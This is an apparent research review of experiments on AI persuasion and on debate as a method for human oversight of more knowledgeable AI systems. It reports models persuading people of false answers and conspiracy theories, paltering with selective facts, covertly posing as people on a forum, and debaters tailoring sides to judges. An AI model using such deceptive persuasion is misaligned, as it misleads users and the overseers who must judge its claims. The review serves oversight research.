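Telling a model to be truthful may not be enough to make its claims accurate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*, in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Supplying facts was one of the best predictors of success. Although the researchers had told the models to stick to facts, models in the United States, Canada and Poland made substantially more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates. As with televised debates,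 though, changes in support for a candidate can't show whether truth has an advantage.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories allow a better test, because most of them are very probably false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people talk with a version of GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. The researchers expected the model to succeed where earlier attempts had failed, because it could draw on a lot of information and answer the specific evidence each person found convincing. Belief fell by an average of 20%, according to Nautilus, and the reduction was still there two months later.

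The model argued only for the truth here, so this result, which seems to favor evidence, doesn't show whether false claims would persuade as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested arguments on both sides in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against it. One experiment used a version of the model without its safeguards, another used the standard version, and a third used the standard version told to make only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100.

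| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.7 |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard, told to be truthful | −11.2 | +4.8 |

In the first two experiments, the model persuaded people equally well in either direction. Most participants started near the middle of the scale, so many would have ended up on whichever side the model took.

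People also rated the model that argued for the conspiracy more highly. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the model that argued against the conspiracy, and found it more collaborative. The researchers suggest that it seemed friendlier because it agreed with something people already half believed. A judge asked which debater argued better might therefore favour the false side even if both sides had moved her belief equally far.

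Truth did have one advantage, which was that it produced large changes in belief more often. Arguing against the theory changed belief by 40 points or more in 16% of people, while arguing for it did so in only 8%. A reward based on the verdict would not reflect this difference, but one based on doublings of the judge's odds would. For example, one person who falls from 50% to 10% counts as 3.2 doublings, while two people who rise from 50% to 70% count as 2.4 in total, although both cases add up to 40 points.

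Telling the model to be truthful gave truth a much larger advantage, because accurate facts give less support to a conspiracy theory. Part of the effect came from conversations in which the model was told to argue for the conspiracy but did not really do so. This happened about 15% of the time, and in many of these conversations the model started to argue for the theory but abandoned it as it brought in accurate facts. But even when the researchers compared only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, arguing against the conspiracy worked better by about 3 points.

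Some of the most accurate conversations in favour of conspiracies were still quite persuasive, because the model picked out suspicious-sounding facts and left out the context. This is called paltering, and checking each statement separately will not catch it. Rules that keep debaters accurate, such as the verified quotations in some debate experiments, should therefore help the true side but not guarantee that it wins. Enforcing these rules with software is also better than instructing debaters to follow them, because a debater trained to win may learn to ignore an instruction that makes it lose.

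### Questions with a known answer

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions, which are closer to those in debate experiments. People answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. A follow-up used DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions. The last column shows the accuracy expected if a coin toss decided which answer the persuader defended.

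| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% |

A lone adviser that was as likely to be wrong as right did not make people more accurate. Claude's lies lowered people's accuracy slightly more than its honest help raised it, but someone who already gets 70% right has less room to improve than to get worse. Comparing odds corrects for this. On their own, people gave about 2.4 right answers for every wrong one. Claude roughly doubled those odds, to 4.7, when it argued for the truth and halved them, to 1.2, when it argued against it, so true claims were hardly more persuasive than false ones.

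It is less clear what made Claude persuasive. Liu, Salvi and colleagues suspect it was Claude's use of words that express total conviction, such as "completely". A liar can use such words as freely as anyone else. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues looked for these words in the conversations they studied and found that the AI systems used fewer of them than the humans did.

People in the quiz learned to be more careful. With each question on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, they became less likely to follow it, but they did not become reliably less likely to follow it when it argued for the right one. After Claude defended a wrong answer to people who remained at least 80% confident in the right one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. This caution protects people only if they know some of the answers. A judge who knows none of them won't notice when the adviser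 is wrong unless an opponent points it out.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) did find a truth advantage with a single persuader. People who received only a bare hint were as likely to abandon a true answer for a false one as the reverse. True claims were more persuasive than false ones when the persuader had to argue its case, perhaps because defending a false position leads to contradictions that people can spot. This supports the idea behind debate. However, the advantage was smaller when the persuader was a language model than when it was a person, and it may shrink further as models become more persuasive. Short exchanges may have limited the advantage, since people and persuaders exchanged only about two turns per question in the quiz, which left little time for contradictions to appear. But short exchanges can't explain the conspiracy experiments,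 where people could send up to ten messages and true claims were still no more persuasive than false ones on average.

### When a second AI replies

If an honest AI and a lying one persuade equally well alone, debate can help only if the honest one gains more from replying to the other. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came close to testing this. After GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy theory, an AI corrected its false claims one by one in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. So beliefs that an AI has just created are not hard to reverse. But the researchers had already told participants that the first AI might have misled them, which no judge of a debate would know. They also did not test whether a lying AI could "correct" an honest one, and on social media, false corrections have worked about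 as well as true ones.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) offers weak evidence that people are less likely to change their opinion when a chatbot is balanced. Of 83 people who discussed an issue with a chatbot, 59% changed their opinion if the chatbot always disagreed with them, but only 31% did if it was balanced. This isn't evidence about accuracy, since a person who keeps their opinion may be wrong. Studies designed to test AI debate, such as *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) and the one by Carro and colleagues, instead have two opposed AI systems argue before the same judge.

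### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI systems have much less visible influence than the experiments suggest. Linch trusts that impression more than the experiments, and places current AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional in persuasive ability, broadly defined to include building relationships and capturing attention.

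The best evidence for this view comes from a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Researchers built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four ordinary weeks, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly trying to persuade some of them to support a universal basic income. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject moved the views of some people who had used the unmodified chatbot by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as far.

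Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, gives the likely reason, which is that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is too small to transform elections. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

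Lab tests can also understate how persuasive AI systems are. Linch compares two tests based on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's test, paid raters put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran a similar model on the forum itself, it reached about the 98th percentile, partly by posing as people such as a trauma counsellor.

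Whoever is right about voters, the objection applies much less to AI debate. Campaigners struggle to hold the attention of voters, who can close the chat, but the designers of a debate can require the judge to read what the debaters write. She also gives her verdict at once, before the effect can fade. Her situation is much more like the single open conversation in the field experiment than the eight weeks of covert persuasion.

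A judge might resist false claims better than a paid survey participant, because she knows that one of the debaters may be defending a false answer and she has a reason to get the verdict right. The quiz partly tested this, because its participants earned money for correct answers and the researchers had warned them that their partner's advice might not be helpful. Claude still lowered their accuracy by 15 points when it argued for the wrong answer.

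## Do human judges find the truth when the debaters know more than they do?

When an AI system argues alone, false answers persuade people about as well as true ones. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tested whether adding an opponent changes this, using debaters who had read a long story and judges who had not. Debate did not help judges find the truth in two early experiments, but it did in two later ones. The second of the later experiments suggested that debate helps more when the debaters are more persuasive.

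### Questions about an unfamiliar story

All four experiments took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The researchers kept two answers to each question, the right one and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

One question is what an alien ship carrying captured humans mainly cares about. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer who defended the wrong answer quoted a real line in which the ship mentions its masters, then argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. A judge who hasn't read the story can't know that it never mentions bounty hunters.

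The two later experiments used only questions that most people had answered wrong after 45 seconds with the story and everyone had answered right with unlimited time. The stories are fiction, so judges could rarely rely on what they already knew. In the 2023 experiment, judges began 91% of debates with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer. Judges who start with a strong belief may behave differently, and none of these experiments tested them.

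### Short debates that did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to defend assigned answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if that answer was wrong. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look through the story. For some questions they had only the story, and for others they also had the quotations for both answers, with or without the arguments.

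With the story alone, judges were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding quotations raised their accuracy to between 72% and 74%, but when judges also saw the arguments, it was only 68% to 72%. Parrish and colleagues thought the format might be the reason, because the writers had worked independently, without replying to each other's arguments.

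Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this later the same year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments, kept the best 16 of 32 judges, and gave them five minutes per judgement. The table shows the results after the rebuttals.

| What judges saw | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
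| Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Story, quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The differences could easily be due to chance, but they don't suggest that arguing helped. The arguments were not especially weak. Raters gave them more than 7 out of 10 on average, and rated arguments for the right answer higher.

### Skilled human debaters

Michael and colleagues, from the same laboratory at New York University, made judges depend much more on the debaters. Judges could no longer look at the story, only at the passages that debaters quoted. They could question the debaters after each round and decide when to end the debate. Nineteen people, including 12 members of the university's debate team, took turns debating and judging.

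Judges stated how likely they thought each answer was, and received a score for it:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who is 50% confident scores −1 before the penalty for extra rounds. One who is 95% confident scores −0.07 if she is right and −4.3 if she is wrong, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply. The penalty discourages judges from prolonging the debate until they have seen most of the story.

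As described earlier, judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies, a difference that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers added consultancy months after the debates began, when some participants had changed, but the difference remained after they allowed for who was judging.

Judges in consultancies did worse than judges in debates because the consultant chose what they saw. They did worse even though they saw more of the story, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5% in debates. Consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent in a debate would have a strong reason to reveal.

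Debate also improved calibration. The average gap between judges' final confidence and how often they were right was 11 percentage points in debates and 17 in consultancies. In debates, judges were usually too cautious when less than 90% confident and too confident above that. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time.

Overconfidence did more damage in consultancy. Judges there scored −1.24 on average, worse than if they had said 50% at the start and stopped. A judge who was right 74% of the time, as they were, but always claimed to be 95% confident would average about −1.18, even without the penalty for extra rounds.

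Michael and colleagues also had GPT-4 play the debaters and consultants, with people still judging.

| | GPT-4 argued | People argued |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy in debate | 78% | 84% |
| Judge accuracy in consultancy | 80% | 74% |

When GPT-4 argued, debate had no advantage over hearing only one side, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges who heard only its case for the wrong answer were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% for those who heard only its case for the right one. GPT-4 also debated poorly, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

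Judges were six points more accurate in debate when people argued instead of GPT-4, and six points less accurate in consultancy. If people are the more skilled debaters, this would be good news for AI debate, because AI systems are becoming more skilled. But neither difference was statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in much more than skill.

### Making the debaters more persuasive

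Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this more directly, using only language models as debaters. Two copies of a model argued for three rounds, making their opening cases, criticising each other's arguments and then answering the criticisms. Each argument was limited to 150 words, because model judges tend to favour longer arguments even when they are worse. Consultants had 300 words, so that judges read the same amount in consultancy as in debate.

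Debaters put quotations between special tags, and software searched the story for the same words, disregarding punctuation and capital letters. It marked exact matches as verified and all other quotations as unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Model judges ignored the labels under the original instructions, and false quotations counted against a debater only after the researchers made the instructions stricter.

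Khan and colleagues used two methods to make debaters more persuasive:

- **Best-of-N selection.** The debater writes several versions of its argument, for example 16. A second model, which has not seen the story, estimates how likely each version is to win the judge over, and the debater uses the one with the highest estimate.
- **Critique-and-refinement.** A model that has read the story writes several criticisms of a draft. Another model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites its argument in response.

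Neither method uses the right answer. Both aim only at the judge's approval, as debate training would.

The researchers then measured persuasiveness in a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of selection and critique. In each match, the debaters argued every question twice and swapped answers in between, so neither could gain from having the easier side. The results gave each debater an Elo rating, the system used in chess. If one debater's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected share of wins is

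1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection had a rating of 141, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with the same selection had a rating of −60. The 201-point gap means GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of their debates.

Selection raised debaters' win rates more than critique did, but the choice of model mattered more than either method. Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 selection beat unmodified Claude 2.1 in 60% of debates, while GPT-4-Turbo with 16 critiques beat unmodified GPT-4-Turbo in only 50.4%.

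### More persuasive, more accurate

The table shows judge accuracy when GPT-4-Turbo argued with best-of-16 selection. The model judge was also GPT-4-Turbo. The human results for consultancy and debate come from 21 people and 47 questions, while the one for the question alone comes from a separate set of 24 questions.

| | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |
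| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Under the scoring used earlier, a debater defending the right answer would earn an average of 0.52 with the model judge and 0.76 with human judges. The model judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between that judge's accuracy with no knowledge of the story and its accuracy with the full text.

Khan and colleagues gave each debater one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended right answers, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Human judges were also significantly less accurate when the debaters were GPT-3.5-Turbo or Claude 2.1 than when they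 were GPT-4-Turbo, which had a higher rating.

In consultancy, however, greater persuasiveness lowered the model judge's accuracy. With the strongest settings, the model judge was 22 points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and human judges were 10 points more accurate.

Part of the decline in judges' accuracy under consultancy is arithmetic, because half of the consultant's answers are wrong. Suppose a consultant convinces the judge 90% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. It wins 70% of the time overall, and the judge is also right 70% of the time, since she is right when she accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one. If practice raises the consultant's success rates to 98% and 82%, it wins 90% of the time and the judge's accuracy falls to 58%. Her accuracy cannot exceed 60% with any consultant that wins 90% of the time, and it is exactly 50%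 with one that always wins.

Debate has no such limit. One of two equal debaters must lose, so both can become more persuasive without making the judge less accurate. The rise in judge accuracy under debate is therefore the more informative finding, because the design did not guarantee it.

### What people's judgements added

The human part of the experiment also bears on Irving and Askell's 2019 question of whether researchers can identify good judges without an answer key. Khan and colleagues started with 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions well. When the researchers later checked the answers, ranking people by agreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Ranking by agreement would fail on questions where most people share a misconception, because the few who were right would look like poor judges.

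Human judges were somewhat underconfident in debates, which makes their confidence useful. Discarding every verdict given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. Model judges were overconfident. Swapping the order of the two answers sometimes reversed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict, and in a quarter of the cases the researchers examined, it was more than 98% confident both times.

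Several people judged each question. Combining their verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Voting can't correct mistakes that most judges share, so most judges can have been wrong on only one or two of the 47 questions. However, each judge read a newly generated debate, so some of the improvement may come from having several debates rather than several judges.

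### How much do the quotations explain?

Optimising a lone AI for persuasion tended to make its claims less accurate, and listeners couldn't tell which ones were false. In Khan's debates, software marked which quotations were genuine, and judges were told to distrust the rest. More persuasive debaters used more and longer verified quotations, and invented fewer. So debaters in this experiment were persuasive partly because they quoted the story accurately.

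In a further test, Khan and colleagues separated the quotations from the arguments, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was least accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, because those with the wrong answer could invent evidence. It was most accurate when debaters could quote but not argue, so adding arguments to the quotations helped the false side more than the true one. The researchers kept the arguments anyway because they make debates easier for people to read. Human judges may also have relied mainly on quotations, since 13 of the 16 who answered a questionnaire said they did.

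Much of the improvement over judging from the question alone (from 48% to 76%, or from 60% to 88%) therefore probably comes from seeing relevant parts of the story. Opposition still matters because it determines which parts the judge sees. A consultant can quote as freely as a debater but can leave out whatever hurts its case. In the human trials, 74% of mistakes in consultancy involved a judge who couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In debates that judges got wrong, the most common problem was that the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, which happened in 67% of them.

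The debates resemble the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, in which the debaters revealed pixels and made no arguments. Both are good evidence that two opponents can pick out useful information for a judge who can't see everything, but much weaker evidence that a judge can follow an argument between systems that reason better than she does.

### Why the short debates failed

Michael and colleagues offered three explanations for the disappointing 2022 results. Writers did not have to keep defending their arguments until the judge had no doubts left, so lying was less risky. Judges could not ask questions. Judges could also look through the story themselves, so they may have paid little attention to the arguments.

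Later results count against the first two explanations. Khan's human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones got worse after that. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that, with trained debaters, judges were equally accurate after one turn or two. Longer debates could still help people, since a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael's experiment ended after one round, before either side had answered the other.

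The third explanation fits the evidence better, and the choice of comparison probably matters too. In the 2022 experiments, the judges without arguments had the story and quotations for both answers. They were right about 75% of the time, so the arguments were being tested against a well-informed judge. Khan's judges without a debate had only the question. The experiments used different sets of questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but the findings are consistent. In 2022, quotations helped people and arguments added nothing, and in 2024, a model judge did best with quotations alone.

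### Does the title claim too much?

Critics objected that the title of the 2024 paper *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* presents a result from one kind of task as a general truth. The debaters had read a story that the judge had not, but they were not necessarily better at reasoning. The conference version's abstract had the same problem, since it said that debate "consistently helps" without naming the task. A later version specifies that the result was on QuALITY.

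The researchers' own earlier attempts support this objection. Before they turned to hidden stories, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten ordinary tests. On nine of them, it did worse than it could without a debate. Debates between GPT-4 debaters also didn't help Claude 2 as a judge when it had all the information they had. The researchers thought Claude 2 might be too weak to judge the arguments and recommended trying again with better models.

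They also warned that the method needs evidence the judge can verify. Software can check a quotation from a short story, but a scientific dispute may depend on hundreds of papers, or on knowledge a model absorbed in training and can't trace to a source. Michael and colleagues make a similar point about an expert's intuition, which may come from thousands of examples that no short quotation can convey.

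Another caveat is that two copies of the same model may not be equally skilled opponents. Developers had trained these models to be helpful and honest, and the models sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Such an imbalance would exaggerate the truth advantage, but it doesn't easily explain why the advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive. If honesty training had only held back the side defending the wrong answer, we would expect selecting for persuasive arguments to help that side catch up, as it seems to have done in consultancy.

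Choosing the best of 16 or 32 drafts is also a much weaker form of optimization than training, so it may have missed the most effective lies. Even the human debaters of 2023 may have missed the best ways to deceive a judge. Dan Valentine, one of Khan's co-authors, reported that GPT-4 also judged the human debates from that experiment more accurately than it judged the consultancies. But he noted that those debaters had been writing for people, and he expected them to try stranger tactics if they knew a model would judge them.

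A debater trained to look for weak spots might start with questions that quotations can't easily settle. In 26% of the debates that Khan's human judges got wrong, the right answer was hard to show by quoting the story, and in 14% it depended on large inferences from the text. The researchers assigned the sides, so no debater could look for such questions and choose the wrong answer on purpose.

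## Does debate help judges who start with the wrong belief?

The judges in the story experiments usually began with no opinion about the answer. An overseer will often have one, and it may be wrong. Researchers have tested debate on people who already had an opinion in two experiments, one with claims about COVID-19 and the other with little-known facts about technology. In both, people were more accurate on average after a debate. But most of those who started with the wrong answer kept it, and debate corrected them no more often than a lone adviser did. Debate did better than the adviser because it misled far fewer of the people who started with the right answer.

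### Claims about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that talking can produce droplets that stay in the air for 8 to 14 minutes.

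Judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. In debates, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued alone. The AI systems could cite web pages that the judge couldn't read, including unreliable pages that supported the false side. Each format had 448 sessions. The table shows judge accuracy.

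| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The reported benefit is larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points, versus 4.7 for sceptics) because it is measured against consultancy, in which judges hear from a lone adviser. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics slightly more accurate. The 4.7-point difference among sceptics could be chance, and so could the contrast between the two groups.

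The labels "sceptic" and "mainstream" also don't reliably identify which judges started out wrong. Sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges at the start, presumably because people's opinions about the origin of a virus have little to do with their beliefs about how long droplets stay in the air. Grouping judges by whether their first answer was right and how confident they were in it is more informative.

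| Initial confidence | Wrong judges corrected: debate | Wrong judges corrected: consultancy | Right judges misled: debate | Right judges misled: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40% | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| 40–70% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| 70–100% | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

Debate misled significantly fewer of the judges who started with the right answer, whatever their level of confidence. The differences in how many initially wrong judges it corrected were not significant. Judges who were confident in a wrong answer were the hardest to correct, and only a third of them changed their answer after a debate.

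Debate also improved judges' calibration, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate lowered the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy raised it from 0.266 to 0.335.

The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Debate's higher accuracy may therefore come partly from better or more practised judges. Selection and practice can't easily explain why the same judges became more accurate during the debates, but the selected judges may gain more from a debate than most people would.

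### A lone adviser who disagrees with the judge

When an AI adviser in the consultancy sessions argued alone against the judge's first answer, judges switched more often if the adviser was defending the right answer. They switched in 74.7% of the 83 such sessions where their first answer was wrong and in 50.7% of the 140 where it was right, a difference of 24 percentage points.

That is a larger advantage than in the quiz and conspiracy experiments, where true and false claims were about equally persuasive. One possible reason is that judges who were already right knew something relevant, which would make them harder to persuade even with a good argument. The adviser also had better material for true answers. The researchers easily found reliable sources for those, but often had to search untrustworthy sites for anything that supported the false side.

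Even with this advantage, the adviser did more harm than good when it disagreed with judges, because most of them had started with the right answer. It corrected 62 of the 83 who were wrong and misled 71 of the 140 who were right. At the same rates, with 100 judges in each group, it would have corrected 75 and misled 51.

### Little-known facts with no hidden sources

Carro and colleagues used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters and gave them no sources that the judge couldn't see. They wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments, each with a true and a false statement. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. Each of the 507 participants judged only one debate or consultancy. The researchers also asked each participant about a general belief,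 such as whether supersonic aircraft exist at all, and kept the numbers of people who were right and wrong about it roughly equal.

| | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, right general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, wrong general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

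The 16-point gain from debate was statistically significant for the whole group, but not for either half of it. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, although it raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73%. With so few people, the 9-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate, because this group happened to start with unusually low accuracy. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with other judges. Their accuracy rose by 11 points and 4 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10-point gain is closer to the 7-point gain in the COVID-19 experiment.

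Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. It is therefore unclear whether a debate that corrects one mistake also corrects related ones.

The choice of questions may have favoured the debater with the true answer. In all ten topics, the true general belief was that scientists had achieved something, and the false one was that they hadn't. Debaters had to argue consistently with the general belief behind their answer, so a debater with the false answer about supersonic flights had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Its opponent could point out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. A debater free to choose its own lies would probably pick subtler ones. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves,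 without having experts check them.

Because this experiment had no hidden sources, it is more like a capability gap than the story experiments were. But the debaters still knew facts that the judges didn't, and could state them. The questions did not require the judges to follow difficult reasoning.

### Who changed their minds

The table compares the two experiments, using the numbers of judges who switched. The technology debates include all 324 people.

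| | COVID-19, debate | COVID-19, consultancy | Technology, debate | Technology, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong judges corrected | 45% | 46% | 35% | 41% |
| Right judges misled | 15% | 31% | 16% | 44% |

An opponent makes it harder to persuade the judge, whether the claim is true or false. In the COVID-19 experiment, a lone adviser with the right answer persuaded 75% of the judges who initially disagreed, but a debater with the right answer persuaded only 45%. When arguing for the wrong answer, the success rate fell from 51% for a lone adviser to 15% for a debater. Opposition reduced false persuasion slightly more than true persuasion (36 percentage points compared with 30). A difference in this direction favors debate, but this one is small enough to be chance.

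In each experiment, judges also kept their first answer in 74% of debates, whereas the true answer won 70% of the COVID-19 debates and 59% of the technology debates. On the scoring used earlier, a debater that always defended the truth would earn an average of 0.40 on the COVID-19 claims and 0.17 on the technology questions, while one that always defended the judge's first answer would earn 0.48 and 0.49. Training on these scores would therefore reward debaters for telling judges what they already believe, if the debaters could find out what that was and choose their side.

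### Debaters that choose the judge's side

Unlike the two experiments above, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) let debaters choose which side to defend. It used 145 moral and other questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. The researchers first recorded the views of four language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Then they described a judge who would probably hold the opposite view and asked each model to choose a side to defend.

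All four models abandoned their own view much more often than when they knew nothing about the judge. The researchers had told them to convince the judge, so this was a sensible way to follow instructions. But nobody had trained these models to win debates, and such training would strengthen the incentive to abandon their own view.

The same experiments offer some support for the idea that lying is hard, since models won more often when they defended their own view. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a question about 78% to 86% of the time, whichever models were arguing. The debaters may have won more often with their own views because the judge shared them. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it generally preferred those that models had written against their own views.

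Hiding the judge's beliefs from the debaters, as Carro and colleagues did in their 2026 experiments, is a precaution against arguments tailored to those beliefs. In another part of the COVID-19 study, Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o play judges with the backgrounds and beliefs of real people. These simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew their beliefs and 77.3% when they didn't. So tailoring arguments to the judge did no visible harm, at least when debaters had to defend the side they were given.

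### When the judge knows the model's answer

A judge can also get a wrong belief from the system she is supposed to oversee. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery or Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to research.

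GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. People were right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, so after weeks of research they were no more accurate than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers. On average, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong, but the increase was smaller when it was wrong. One participant explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

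It is reasonable to become somewhat more confident in an answer after looking for problems and finding none. Suppose a person is 75% sure of each of GPT-4's answers, and her research would expose 40% of the wrong ones and cast no doubt on the right ones. If she finds no problem with an answer, she should be 83% sure of it. But of ten wrong answers, she would expose four and become more confident in the other six, so her average confidence in the ten should fall from 75% to 50%. A rise in average confidence in wrong answers therefore suggests that people searched badly or read too much into what they found. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and the available sources may have been unusually misleading on those.

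An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues came close to a debate with several rounds, which they did not test. In it, 192 people discussed questions with a language model, and half first read arguments for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people who only talked to it 69%, and people who also read the arguments 73%. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of the paper, adds that the arguments made people more accurate on questions where the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

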